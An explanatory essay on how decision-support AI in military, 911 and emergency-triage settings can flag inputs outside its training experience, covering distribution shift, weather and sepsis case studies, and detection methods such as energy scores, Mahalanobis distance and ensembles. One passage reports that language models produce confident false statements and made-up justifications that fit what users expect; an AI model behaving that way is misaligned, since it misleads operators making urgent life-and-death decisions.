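# How decision-support AI can tell operators that a situation is outside its experience

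## Why a fast adviser should say when it is out of its depth

A decision-support model is an AI system that gives a person, called the operator, a prediction, a ranking or a recommendation and leaves the operator to decide how to act on it. Military staffs, emergency call centres and hospitals use such models when they have to decide quickly. Some models score a single risk from a dozen numbers, while others are large language models that summarise intelligence or draft plans. All of them learned from examples and tend to do worse in situations that don't resemble those examples, but their output often looks the same either way. A novelty flag is a message to the operator that the situation is outside the model's experience.

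More than 100,000 personnel already use the Maven Smart System, according to a Pentagon official cited by Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The US Army's 18th Airborne has used it to support artillery fire, as Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) note in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a guide for commanders from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. American emergency call centres are at an earlier stage. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of 911 centres use, pilot or evaluate AI, a figure that includes centres only considering a product. The 740 professionals who responded wanted AI to start with routine work such as transcription and translation, which is far removed from advising on who gets an ambulance.

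### Three operators

Suppose a watch officer on a warship sees an aircraft on the radar that does not answer the radio. A model compares its speed, height, course and radar emissions with those in its training data and labels it "hostile, 94%" on the screen. The aircraft is a research drone of a type missing from those data. The officer has about two minutes to decide whether to warn it off, ask for help or prepare to fire. Much of this technology already exists. Lockheed Martin (2026) announced a flight test in which a model aboard an F-35 fighter generated its own identification and put it on the pilot's display. The Aviationist's *F-35 Tested with AI-Enhanced Combat Identification Capability* (2026) describes the aim as quick identification of unknown emitters, which are sources of radar or radio signals picked up by the aircraft's sensors.

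*Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) describes software from the Danish company Corti that processes every 911 medical call in the city. When the software classes a call as suitable for a nurse-staffed advice line, it sends the dispatcher a pop-up message. The fire department leaves the decision to the dispatcher and does not penalise anyone for ignoring a prompt. A wrong transfer can be serious, because callers on the nurse line may wait hours for an ambulance. A caller might one day report only a sore throat and tiredness, which are common in minor calls, after breathing fumes from a burning battery store, an accident that no earlier Seattle call involved.

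Triage nurses sort arriving patients by urgency, using clinical judgment and the limited information available at first contact (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026, *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*). *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that three emergency departments in one American health system introduced between 2021 and 2023. The tool uses a patient's age, sex, means of arrival, five vital signs, main complaint and active medical problems to estimate the chances of critical care (death in hospital or admission to intensive care), emergency surgery and hospital admission. If either of the first two chances passes a set threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2, the most urgent. Otherwise, it recommends a level from 3 to 5 based on the chance of admission. The recommendation appears within seconds, with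 an explanation in ordinary language, and the nurse may assign a different level. The tool recommends a level for a patient whose disease is new to the region just as it does for any other patient.

All three operators formally make the final decision, and the usual defence of decision support rests on that. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military use, object that these systems shape the decision before the human gets involved. The officer who reads "hostile, 94%" starts from that assessment. Having the final say is most useful when operators know which outputs to check, and so far nothing on any of the three screens helps them tell.

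### What a model learns from data

A model of this kind is a mathematical formula with anywhere from a few dozen to many billions of adjustable numbers. Developers collect past cases with known outcomes. For triage, each case includes what the nurse recorded on arrival and whether the patient later went to intensive care. A training procedure repeatedly runs the cases through the formula, compares each output with the recorded outcome and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The final formula captures regularities that held across the cases, such as a link between low oxygen saturation and later intensive care, but it contains no list of the situations that the cases left out.

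The training distribution is the range of situations, with their frequencies, from which the model learned. The frequencies matter as much as the range, because a model learns far less from three poisonings than from thousands of cases of chest pain. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if the training distribution would produce it very rarely or never. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. If it learned from images of Houston, it may do poorly on Russian or German towns, where the landscape looks different. Inputs can also become OOD over time. Models that had successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits.

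Developers often proceed as if training data, test data and the data a system receives in use all come from one distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls this the closed-world assumption. A good test score is a fair forecast of performance in service when the assumption holds, but otherwise it applies only to cases like those in the test.

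### Why there is always an answer

A formula returns a value for any numbers put into it, even when they describe a case it wasn't designed for. The triage tool has no separate level for patients unlike any on record, so it assigns them one of the same five levels as everyone else.

The watch officer's 94% shows how an answer can also look confident. Many classifiers compute a raw score for each possible label, then turn the scores into percentages with a step called softmax, which raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. If a familiar kind of aircraft scores 5 for hostile, 2 for friendly and 1 for civilian, softmax gives "hostile" 94%. If the research drone matches no label well and scores −5, −8 and −9, softmax still gives "hostile" 94%, because the percentages depend only on the gaps between the scores. A strange input can also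 produce high raw scores, because training did not constrain the scores for such inputs. The percentage only compares the three labels with one another, assuming that one of them fits, but an officer is likely to read more into it.

Large language models, which are now part of some military systems, generate text in a similar way. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and some piece always follows. Any admission of doubt in the text comes from this same process. Probasco and colleagues warn that such models produce confident false statements and made-up justifications that tend to fit what the user expected.

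Low confidence is also different from unfamiliarity. Someone who has watched a fair coin land thousands of times knows the odds almost exactly but still cannot predict the next toss. Similarly, a model can be properly unsure about a very ordinary patient and highly confident about one who resembles nobody in its data, so a confidence figure on the screen cannot replace a novelty flag.

### What the clock does

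An operator with enough time can catch a bad output by ringing the caller back, asking a colleague or looking at the raw radar track, but the operators discussed here have little time. Triage nurses must combine complaints, vital signs and history within 3 to 5 minutes, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*. Military developers are trying to shorten the interval further, and Tucker (2026) reported on one such effort in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. In US Air Force experiments that Collins (2026) covered in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, AI systems produced thousands of solutions to the problems they received, more than any staff could work through one by one. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that people may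 not be able to keep up with AI targeting, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

A flag's usefulness depends on the time budget, which is the time between the flag and the operator's deadline to act. An operator with four minutes left can make a phone call, but one with ten seconds left can at most change the default.

Haste also affects how people treat a system's output. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its silence, without enough checking. Probasco and colleagues describe its extreme form, in which users assume that the system is right even when their own senses indicate otherwise, and mention the Patriot and Aegis weapons systems as examples. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) presents a scenario in which a night nurse's dashboard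 tags a chart "low risk". The nurse moves on to other patients, and a slow rise in heart rate over several hours goes unnoticed until the patient's oxygen level plunges. In another of its scenarios, a weather monitor misses a wind hazard, and the cockpit crew learns of it late and then has "twice the work to do in half the time".

Unfamiliar situations and time pressure tend to occur together. A chemical release or a surprise attack differs from what the model was trained on and also overloads the operator with work. In war, the opponent has reason to create such situations. Adversaries hide their rare and valuable capabilities, which leaves little data to learn from, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that irregular tactics are by definition hard to anticipate in training data. Operators may therefore rely on a model most when they are least able to check it and its training is least relevant.

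### The case for a flag, in five premises

One response is to settle a system's limits before it is used. Probasco and colleagues advise developers and armed forces to test systems under varied conditions and tell users where they perform well. They also want commanders to define when, where and in what context the systems are used. This is sensible, but the operator must still notice, mid-shift, when a case falls outside the tested range. Hodge and colleagues observe that noticing this is not simple in complex environments and calls for monitoring while the system runs.

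The detector, the part of a system that does this monitoring, scores how unfamiliar an input is and raises the novelty flag when the score passes a threshold. A false alarm is a flag on a situation the model handles well. A missed case is an unfamiliar situation that the detector doesn't flag. Lowering the threshold reduces missed cases but adds false alarms, and raising it does the reverse, so whoever sets it is trading one kind of harm against the other.

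The argument for giving operators such a flag depends on five premises:

1. Models err more in unfamiliar situations, often without showing it.
2. A system can detect unfamiliarity as it happens.
3. Flags can be rare and accurate enough for operators to heed them.
4. An operator who receives a flag decides better, even with little time and even when other people stand between the model and the decision.
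5. Developers can train a model to flag, and outsiders can check that it does.

The claim about errors is the easiest to test in principle. Researchers can run a model on cases from a new hospital, city or theatre of war and compare its error rate with the rate on familiar cases kept out of training. A flag would be less necessary if the two rates were about equal. It would also be less necessary if the model's displayed confidence fell as much as its accuracy, since the lower confidence would already warn the operator.

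Detecting unfamiliarity "as it happens" means detecting it in the single case the operator is handling, before the deadline. A method that needs a month of calls to detect that callers have changed would help the people who maintain the model but not the dispatcher. It would be just as damaging if detectors caught the oddities their designers tested them on but missed the ones that occur in service. For example, a detector might flag scrambled radar data but fail to flag the research drone.

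Whether operators heed the flags depends partly on how many are false. Unfamiliar situations are usually uncommon, so a detector that seldom errs on familiar cases can still raise more false alarms than true ones. It also depends on how operators behave, so studies need to record how many flags appear in a real shift, what share of them are false, and how the operator responds to the fiftieth. Even a technically sound detector would not help if every threshold low enough to catch the dangerous cases also produced more flags than people would answer.

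Whether flags improve decisions needs its own test, because even a correct flag can do harm. The direct test is an experiment in which two groups of nurses see the same patients under the same deadline and only one group gets flags. The results would count against flags if the group that got them decided no better, lost time without gaining accuracy, or rejected good advice along with bad. Researchers would also have to look at the cases without a flag, because operators may come to treat an unflagged output as certified. Automation bias would then shift to the absence of a flag, and each case the detector missed would be more harmful than before. In a headquarters, the person who sees the flag is often an analyst, and the commander gets a briefing. If warnings were regularly left out of these briefings, they would not help the commander.

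Training and outside checking belong in one premise because, when nothing unusual is happening, a buyer can't distinguish a model that never flags from one that has nothing to flag. There would be reason to doubt the training if models learned to flag only the kinds of novelty they met in training, or learned to flag constantly because that was the safe course. The checking would be in doubt if auditors with realistic access, using test cases the developer had never seen, could not tell a working flag from a broken one. Flags might still do some good in that case, but hospitals and armed forces would have to rely on the developer's word that they worked.

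## What counts as outside a model's experience

No two patients have exactly the same pulse, temperature and history, so in a trivial sense every case is new to a triage tool. Calling an input out-of-distribution (OOD) means judging that its difference from the training data matters, and the data alone don't settle where to draw the line. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that with data as rich as images, even routine test examples fall outside the region that the training examples enclose. Models extrapolate a little nearly all the time, and their outputs are usually still correct.

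A situation can fall within a system's intended use and still be outside the model's experience. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car that reads European road signs. A Chinese sign is outside the car's intended use. A rare European sign is within it, but the training data may contain too few images of that sign. The training procedure may also have failed to teach the model some other European sign. A driver who follows the instructions for use exactly could still encounter both European signs.

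### Kinds of novelty

Often the objects are familiar and only the conditions are new. For example, a model trained to spot lorries in daytime drone footage may have to find them at night. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs, p(x), changes while the probability of each label given a particular input, p(y|x), stays the same.

Moving a model to a new place can have a similar effect. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, lists changes that disrupt hospital models. Its supplement describes an algorithm that predicted the course of rheumatoid arthritis. The algorithm's score for ranking patients, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.91 at a university hospital to 0.74 at a public one.

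A new category is a harder case because the right answer isn't among those the model can give. The research drone on the watch officer's screen is not hostile, friendly or civilian in any sense the model learned. Medical image models have the same problem. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026), a review of skin imaging, reports that the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each diagnosis) of the best algorithm in a 2019 competition fell from 82.0% on familiar images to 58.8% on more varied ones. Diagnoses missing from the training data were particularly difficult.

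Sometimes every feature is familiar and only the combination is new. An aircraft might keep to an airline route at an airliner's height and speed but give off the radar signals of a fighter. The training data might contain thousands of examples of each reading but no example of them together. A detector that checked the readings one at a time would pass the aircraft as normal.

The relation between signs and outcome can also change while the signs stay the same, so the input may look normal. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model that learned to predict deaths from COVID-19 before there was a vaccine and would dangerously overestimate the risk to vaccinated patients. The Seattle caller with a sore throat after a battery fire is another example.

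Corrupt or missing data are sometimes easy to spot, as when software reads a patient's temperature of 98.6°F as 98.6°C. Subtler faults go undetected. The supplement by Finlayson and colleagues describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly performed worse when the data management software changed, because the new software recorded identical measurements slightly differently. Outdated data can look ordinary, as they did before the strike on Minab in Iran.

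Deception differs from all of these in that somebody is trying to defeat the model. Researchers have changed images in ways a person can hardly see, causing a model to fail with high confidence. A military opponent may not need such subtle changes and could fly an armed drone along an airliner's route with a copied identification signal. The better the disguise, the more the input resembles the training data. So a detector that checks only inputs has a fair chance of flagging night footage or an unknown type of aircraft, but may find nothing unusual in a good disguise or a changed disease.

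### Unfamiliar, ambiguous or wrong

A middle-aged patient with chest pain and normal vital signs may have indigestion or the start of a heart attack. The triage tool was trained on thousands of such patients. If one in ten of them were seriously ill, 10% is the right estimate for the next one, although it leaves the nurse unsure. This is ambiguity, where a case resembles the training data but is still hard to judge. More training data of the same sort wouldn't help the nurse decide, but an ECG would.

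With an unfamiliar patient, the 10% itself is suspect. The nurse can act on a sound estimate even when the outcome is uncertain, for instance by ordering the tracing, but an estimate with no basis is better set aside. The nurse can't tell from the confidence figure on the screen which kind of estimate it is.

Whether an input is OOD is also a separate question from whether the model gets it wrong. Guérin and colleagues took photographs of ten kinds of object and made them steadily brighter. The model they tested classified 93.7% of the original pictures correctly, then 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the brightness rose. The slightly brightened pictures already differ from the training data, yet the model classified most of them correctly, and it got some of the originals wrong. Whether the slightly brightened pictures count as OOD is a judgment call, but each classification can be checked against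 the correct answer.

They therefore propose that a monitor should aim to catch likely errors rather than novelty. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which its answer f(x) equals the true answer Ω(x), and a perfect monitor rejects everything outside that set. Scope is specific to each model, so a different model trained on the same data would have a different scope and need a different monitor.

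To test how much the difference between novelty and error matters, researchers simulated a perfect novelty detector, which they could do because they knew which pictures were unfamiliar. They used three standard image collections, each paired with nine sets of unfamiliar pictures that covered new categories, altered conditions and deliberate attacks. With new categories, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the model's errors, because those errors fell on familiar pictures. It did worse with altered conditions and attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers. Six real monitors ranked differently depending on whether the researchers scored them on catching novelty or errors.

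The gap would probably be wider in real use, because unfamiliar cases are much rarer there than in these tests. Suppose 10,000 patients arrive, 100 of them unlike any in the training data, and the tool is wrong about 5% of the familiar patients and half of the unfamiliar ones. It would make 495 errors on familiar patients and 50 on unfamiliar ones. A perfect novelty detector would catch only the 50, about 9% of all errors, and half of its 100 flags would be on patients the tool got right.

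Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, studied agents that learn by trial and error and found it hard in practice to separate harmless unfamiliar events from potentially unsafe ones. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, write that an alert about novelty also doesn't show whether the system has failed or successfully adapted. They propose showing the operator some of the system's internal workings along with the alert.

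Targeting errors is difficult because nobody knows at the moment of decision which outputs are wrong, and a developer can't collect labelled errors from an event that hasn't happened yet. A detector can at least try to measure novelty from the input. Guérin and colleagues accept much of this. They note that most methods for detecting novelty also work as error monitors without modification, and they want unfamiliar examples in the tests. But they ask developers to judge a monitor by the errors it catches, which seems right for a tool whose users care about patients rather than statistics.

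### Storms stronger than any in the data

Weather forecasting allows an unusually clean test of the premise that models err more in unfamiliar situations, because researchers can choose a model's training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on FourCastNet, an AI model that forecasts global weather in six-hour steps. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the training data.

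The researchers made five training sets from weather records for 1979 to 2015. The first was complete, and the second left out every moment at which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger storms have lower pressure at their centres, so this roughly meant removing all cyclones of Category 3 to 5. It also removed a quarter of the data, so the researchers made a third set as a control, removing a quarter at random but keeping strong storms. The fourth set excluded strong storms only in the Western Pacific, and the fifth only in the North Atlantic. They trained five versions of FourCastNet on each set, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

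Hurricane Lee, in 2023, is a typical example. Nearly all forecasts from the models trained on strong storms reached Category 5 pressures, while every forecast from the models trained without them had Lee weaken at first and then recover to about Category 3. When the models trained without strong storms started from a storm stronger than any in their training data, they forecast that it would weaken towards the range they had learned from. Nothing in the output indicated a problem. These models did about as well as the others on ordinary weather, on weaker cyclones and even on the paths of strong ones, so the usual test scores would not have revealed the fault.

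Models trained on strong storms from other regions, but none from the Western Pacific, did better. They forecast that all the tested storms there would intensify, and matched the fully trained models on 3 of 13. The low pressure of winter storms outside the tropics, which remained in every training set, did not help. Those storms work by different physics, so the relationship between their winds and pressures is different. A detector based only on pressure would not have flagged Lee as new, while one based only on location would have flagged Pacific storms that the model could forecast with some skill.

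The experiment is strong evidence for the premise because the control shows that the missing storms, not the smaller amount of data, caused the errors. But it covers only one kind of weather and one early model, which the team chose partly because retraining it took little computing power. They expected other models to share the weakness. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 studies and concluded, on rather narrow evidence, that physics-based forecasts still did better than AI on record-breaking events.

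That conclusion now looks too general. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four newer AI systems, which produce dozens of possible forecasts instead of one, with the leading physics-based system on temperature and wind over land in 2022. The AI systems did better at almost every lead time for heat and cold beyond the local record, though their advantage in wind faded for more extreme records. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports the same for heat.

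Part of the disagreement comes from method. A model that gives a single forecast often learns to predict the average of the possible futures, which is milder than the worst of them. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that even a perfect forecast of the average will seem too low if researchers look only at days that turned out extreme. The choice of score also matters. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that AI models generally come out ahead when false alarms count as worse than misses.

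A local temperature record may also be less new to the model than to the place where it was set. Van Velthoven and colleagues counted a record when the temperature at a location exceeded every value there for the same calendar month since 1979. A June temperature that sets a record in Belgium might be ordinary in Spain, and the model was trained on data from both countries.

Cyclones remain a mixed case. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the best AI model beat the physics-based system at locating about 90% of the 2025 storms they scored, but still underestimated peak winds. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a rainfall model that produced storms more extreme than its training data, from which its developers had held back 96 extreme examples, including Hurricane Harvey. But the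 developers told it to produce an extreme storm, which is easier than recognising that one is coming.

Together, the weather studies support a narrower version of the premise, that models go wrong, sometimes badly and without warning, when nothing in their data behaves like the case at hand. How far they go wrong depends on the model and on what it is predicting. The same forecast can have a storm's path right and its strength wrong, so flagging the whole forecast would mean discarding a correct path.

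### The sepsis alerts of 2020

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Many American hospitals use a model from Epic Systems, a maker of medical record software, that scores patients' risk of sepsis and alerts staff. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital turned off the alerts because nurses reported getting too many. Finlayson and colleagues describe this as an extreme case of novelty, in which the pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis and the model was raising false alerts.

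In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. They counted at most one alert per patient per day and aligned the hospitals by the date of each one's first COVID-19 case.

| Weeks from first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
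| 3 before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 3 after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Within three weeks, the hospitals had 35% fewer patients and 43% more alerts. The nurses were right about the volume of alerts, but Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and even a model that worked perfectly would have flagged a larger share of them.

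Some of the extra alerts may well have been correct, because COVID-19 can cause sepsis. In *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023) found sepsis associated with the virus in 28.2% of infected inpatients at five Massachusetts hospitals between March 2020 and November 2022. An alert on such a patient was right if the model was meant to find sepsis of any kind, but it could mislead if the model was meant to prompt treatment for a bacterial infection, which is what many hospitals had built their procedures around.

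The episode is weak evidence for the premise, though people often cite it as a plain example of a model failing on unfamiliar patients. It shows that a new disease changed the model's output, but not that the model erred more. Nurses also noticed the change from the sheer number of alerts, whereas with Hurricane Lee the change was hidden. A new disease can also have the opposite effect on a model. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu in the United States, relied heavily on the usual seasonal pattern and missed the swine flu pandemic altogether, according to the supplement by Finlayson and colleagues.

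It isn't obvious that a novelty flag would have helped in Michigan. Fever and rapid breathing are common in hospital, and a detector examining one patient at a time might have found each of them ordinary. The change was in how many there were and what was causing it. (A later sepsis system, COMPOSER, does check each patient for unfamiliarity.)

### Why language models blur the line

A hospital with access to the triage tool's training data could check whether it included anyone like the patient at the desk. Nobody outside the developer can do this for most large language models, because the training text is vast and companies disclose little of it. Even full access would not always show whether a request is outside a model's experience. Suppose an emergency planner asks how to evacuate a flooded care home by boat when the nearest bridge is down. The training text may not contain that exact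 request, but it probably contains accounts of floods, care home manuals and advice on handling small boats. Nearly every request is a new combination of familiar parts, and the models handle many of them well.

Flehmig and colleagues note that detection needs a clear separation between what a system has learned and what it hasn't, and that where the two overlap, no method can learn to tell them apart. For a language model, they usually overlap. Some things are still definitely outside, such as a weapon that entered service after the developer collected the training data, or a code word that one unit agreed on this morning.

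The more useful boundary is around what the model answers reliably. Guérin and colleagues mention a definition under which a set of inputs is out-of-distribution (OOD) if the model's accuracy on them falls below a threshold the user chooses. A headquarters could collect a few hundred handwritten logs with known contents and measure how often the model reads the map references correctly. If the staff need 95% accuracy and the model reaches 80%, the task is outside its limits, whatever was in the training text. Both buyers and developers can run this test because it requires no access to that text.

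This definition has drawbacks. Accuracy is measured over a class of requests, so somebody has to decide which class the present request falls into, and a truly new situation may not fit any class that has been tested. A new version of the model can also move the boundary suddenly. Many military and emergency tasks have no single correct answer to score against. Two good evacuation plans may differ completely, and one wrong sentence in a ten-sentence summary can get people killed.

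The warning to the operator also changes, from "this case is unlike the training data" to "the model often gets this kind of case wrong". The new warning covers familiar but hard cases as well as strange ones. An operator can act on it without knowing why the model gets such cases wrong, but it gives less help in deciding whether to gather more facts about the case or set the model aside.

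## How a system can measure unfamiliarity

Detectors differ mainly in how they score unfamiliarity. Most scoring methods come from research on models that label photographs, because researchers can easily test these models on pictures of things they weren't trained to label. The same calculations can run on radar readings or triage records.

### The model's own scores

The quickest score to compute is one the model already produces, so it adds almost no computing time. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the probability a classifier gives its highest-ranked label, max p(y = k | x), and treating a low value as a sign of unfamiliarity. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution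 detection" and describes the score as a baseline that is still hard to beat. When Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, timed several detectors on a photograph classifier, this score took about 7 milliseconds per picture, including the classification itself.

Softmax turned the familiar aircraft's raw scores (5, 2 and 1) and the research drone's (−5, −8 and −9) into the same 94% for "hostile" on the watch officer's screen, so no threshold on the top probability can separate the two. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that the top probability is misleading on its own, but proposed using it to rank cases because it tends to be lower on wrong or unfamiliar examples than on correct ones.

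Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, went back to the raw scores. Their energy score, in its simplest form, is

E(x) = −log(e^f₁ + e^f₂ + … + e^fₖ)

where f₁ to fₖ are the raw scores for the k labels. Training lowers the energy of inputs like those in the training data, so a high energy suggests an unfamiliar one. The familiar aircraft has an energy of −5.07 and the drone has +4.93, which is a wide gap. The formula also explains why the top probability misses it. The logarithm of the top probability equals the energy plus the highest raw score, and both sums (−5.07 + 5 and 4.93 − 5) come to −0.07.

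Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in a real classifier trained on ten kinds of object. It gave a top probability of 1.0 to a photograph of a familiar kind of object and 0.99 to a picture of a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Computing the energy took the same 7 milliseconds in the timings. Energy fails when an unfamiliar input produces high raw scores, and ordinary training does nothing to prevent this.

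In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) correct a distortion in the energy score. They subtract each label's average raw score over familiar data before computing the energy score, because some labels get high raw scores on almost every input. They also argue against relying on any single score, since someone who alters an image to fool the classifier may leave that score unchanged. Their detector therefore adds two more scores. One estimates how small a change inside the network would erase the top label's lead over the average of the next four. The other checks whether the prediction stays the same when the image is mirrored or slightly cropped. The detector gives most weight to whichever score is furthest outside its usual range.

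In tests on altered images, several established detectors did little better than guessing on at least one classifier. That classifier differed from detector to detector, so a buyer could hardly have known in advance which detector to trust. The combined detector held up better, but the attacks targeted the classifier, and nobody tried to fool the combined detector itself. It also has to run the network three times per picture, and it relies on mirroring the picture, which has no obvious equivalent for a triage record.

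### Distance from the training examples

Before a neural network computes its raw scores, it converts the input into a long list of numbers called an internal representation. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point, with inputs that the network processes in similar ways lying close together. A detector can measure how far a new input's point lies from those of the training examples.

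*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced the best-known version, which uses the Mahalanobis distance. The developer first computes the average point μ for each label. The next step is a covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each number varies among familiar cases and how the numbers vary together. For a new input with representation φ(x), the detector computes

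d = (φ(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ)

for each label and keeps the smallest result. The effect of Σ⁻¹ is to discount differences of a kind that is common among familiar cases and magnify the rest.

Suppose the representation had only speed and height, and faster aircraft in the training data usually flew higher, with a correlation of 0.9. An aircraft 1.5 standard deviations above average on both gets a distance of 2.4. One that is just as fast but 1.5 standard deviations below average in height gets a distance of 45, although each reading is ordinary on its own.

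The Mahalanobis distance took 36 milliseconds per picture in the timings, which is slow for the field but negligible for an officer with two minutes. Its weakness is that it assumes the points for each label form a bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that some leading image models badly violate this assumption. In those models, the distance depended heavily on the overall size of the numbers in the list, and inputs with small numbers passed as familiar whatever they showed. Black or single-colour pictures often produce small numbers, so a detector of this kind might accept the black frames from a broken camera as normal. Müller and Hein rescaled the numbers in every list to the same overall size before measuring the distance, which consistently improved detection across 44 models.

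The nearest-neighbour method of Sun and colleagues makes no assumption about the shape of the clouds. It also rescales the lists, then measures the distance from the new point z to the k-th closest training point:

r(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

Choosing a k larger than 1 keeps a single unusual training example from making a strange input look familiar. A test with all of ImageNet, a standard collection with about a thousand photographs for each of a thousand labels, used k = 1,000 and took 10 milliseconds to check each picture. Using a random 1% of the collection, with k = 10, worked about as well and brought the time back to 7 milliseconds.

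This method needs the training examples, or at least their representations, wherever the model runs, and privacy law or a vendor's commercial interests may rule that out. *DIsoN* (Wagner, Saha and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to compare a hospital's scan with training data that stay with the developer. The two sites jointly train a small network to tell the new scan from the old ones, exchanging only the network's adjustable numbers. If the network learns the difference in a few rounds, the scan is probably unfamiliar. DIsoN's approach requires new training for every case, so it is better suited to medical scans that can wait than to urgent decisions about aircraft.

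All distance methods depend on what information the network's representation keeps. A network trained to tell hostile from friendly aircraft may not preserve details that don't help with that task. If it learned to rely on speed and height and mostly ignore radar emissions, its representation of a drone with emissions absent from the training data would be close to those of familiar aircraft, and no distance formula would distinguish it from them.

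One response is to take the representation from a model trained for broader purposes. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses large models trained on microscope slides and written reports together. For each known type of cancer, the detector averages the representation of one example slide with that of a few written phrases naming the disease. The detector treats a new slide as unfamiliar if its representation is not close to any of these averages. The method needs no further training, so it can cover diseases with very few examples.

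It beat 40 other detectors that started from the same representations, but the comparison may overstate its advantage. Most of the others took their scores from an extra classifier, and the team built that classifier with a network designed for photographs, an unusual choice for lists of numbers.

### Disagreement between models

Another approach is to train several models and see whether they agree. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommended five networks by default. All five learn from the same data, but each starts from different random numbers and goes through the examples in a different order. The combined prediction is the average,

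p(y | x) = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₅) / 5

All five models give similar answers on familiar inputs because the training data constrain them there. On inputs far from the data, the random differences between the models have more effect on their answers.

The spread of several models' estimates contains information that their average leaves out. Suppose five triage models each give a patient a 50% chance of admission. For a second patient, they give 10%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 90%, which also average 50%. The first patient looks like a familiar kind of case that could go either way. Little evidence supports the second estimate, but a screen that displayed only the average would show 50% for both patients.

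When an ensemble predicts a quantity, such as wind speed, each network can output an estimate and a variance, which is the expected squared error of that estimate. The total variance of the ensemble is the average of the five variances plus the variance of the five estimates. The average reflects ambiguity that the networks learned from the data, and the variance of the estimates reflects how much the networks disagree.

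An ensemble of five models needs about five times as much computing as one model, though the five can run in parallel and finish almost as quickly. Monte Carlo dropout, a variant that needs less computing, runs a single network several times and randomly switches off some of its parts each time.

Checking for disagreement between models can miss unfamiliar situations, because models with the same training data can make the same mistake. The five FourCastNet models trained without strong cyclones all forecast that Hurricane Lee would initially weaken, so an alarm triggered by disagreement about the direction of change would not have gone off.

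### Rebuilding the input

Some detectors learn what familiar inputs look like separately from the decision-support model. An autoencoder, for example, is a network that compresses an input into a short code and then tries to rebuild the input from that code. Developers train it only on familiar cases. The unfamiliarity score is the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², where x is the input and x̂ is the rebuilt version. The error should be larger for strange inputs because the network never learned to compress them. Scoring an input takes one run of the autoencoder, typically milliseconds for an image or a set of vital signs.

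However, simple inputs can be easy to rebuild whether or not they are familiar. A blank image, for example, needs very little encoded information. Generative models that estimate how probable an input is have a similar problem. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes how models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than the photographs they had learned from.

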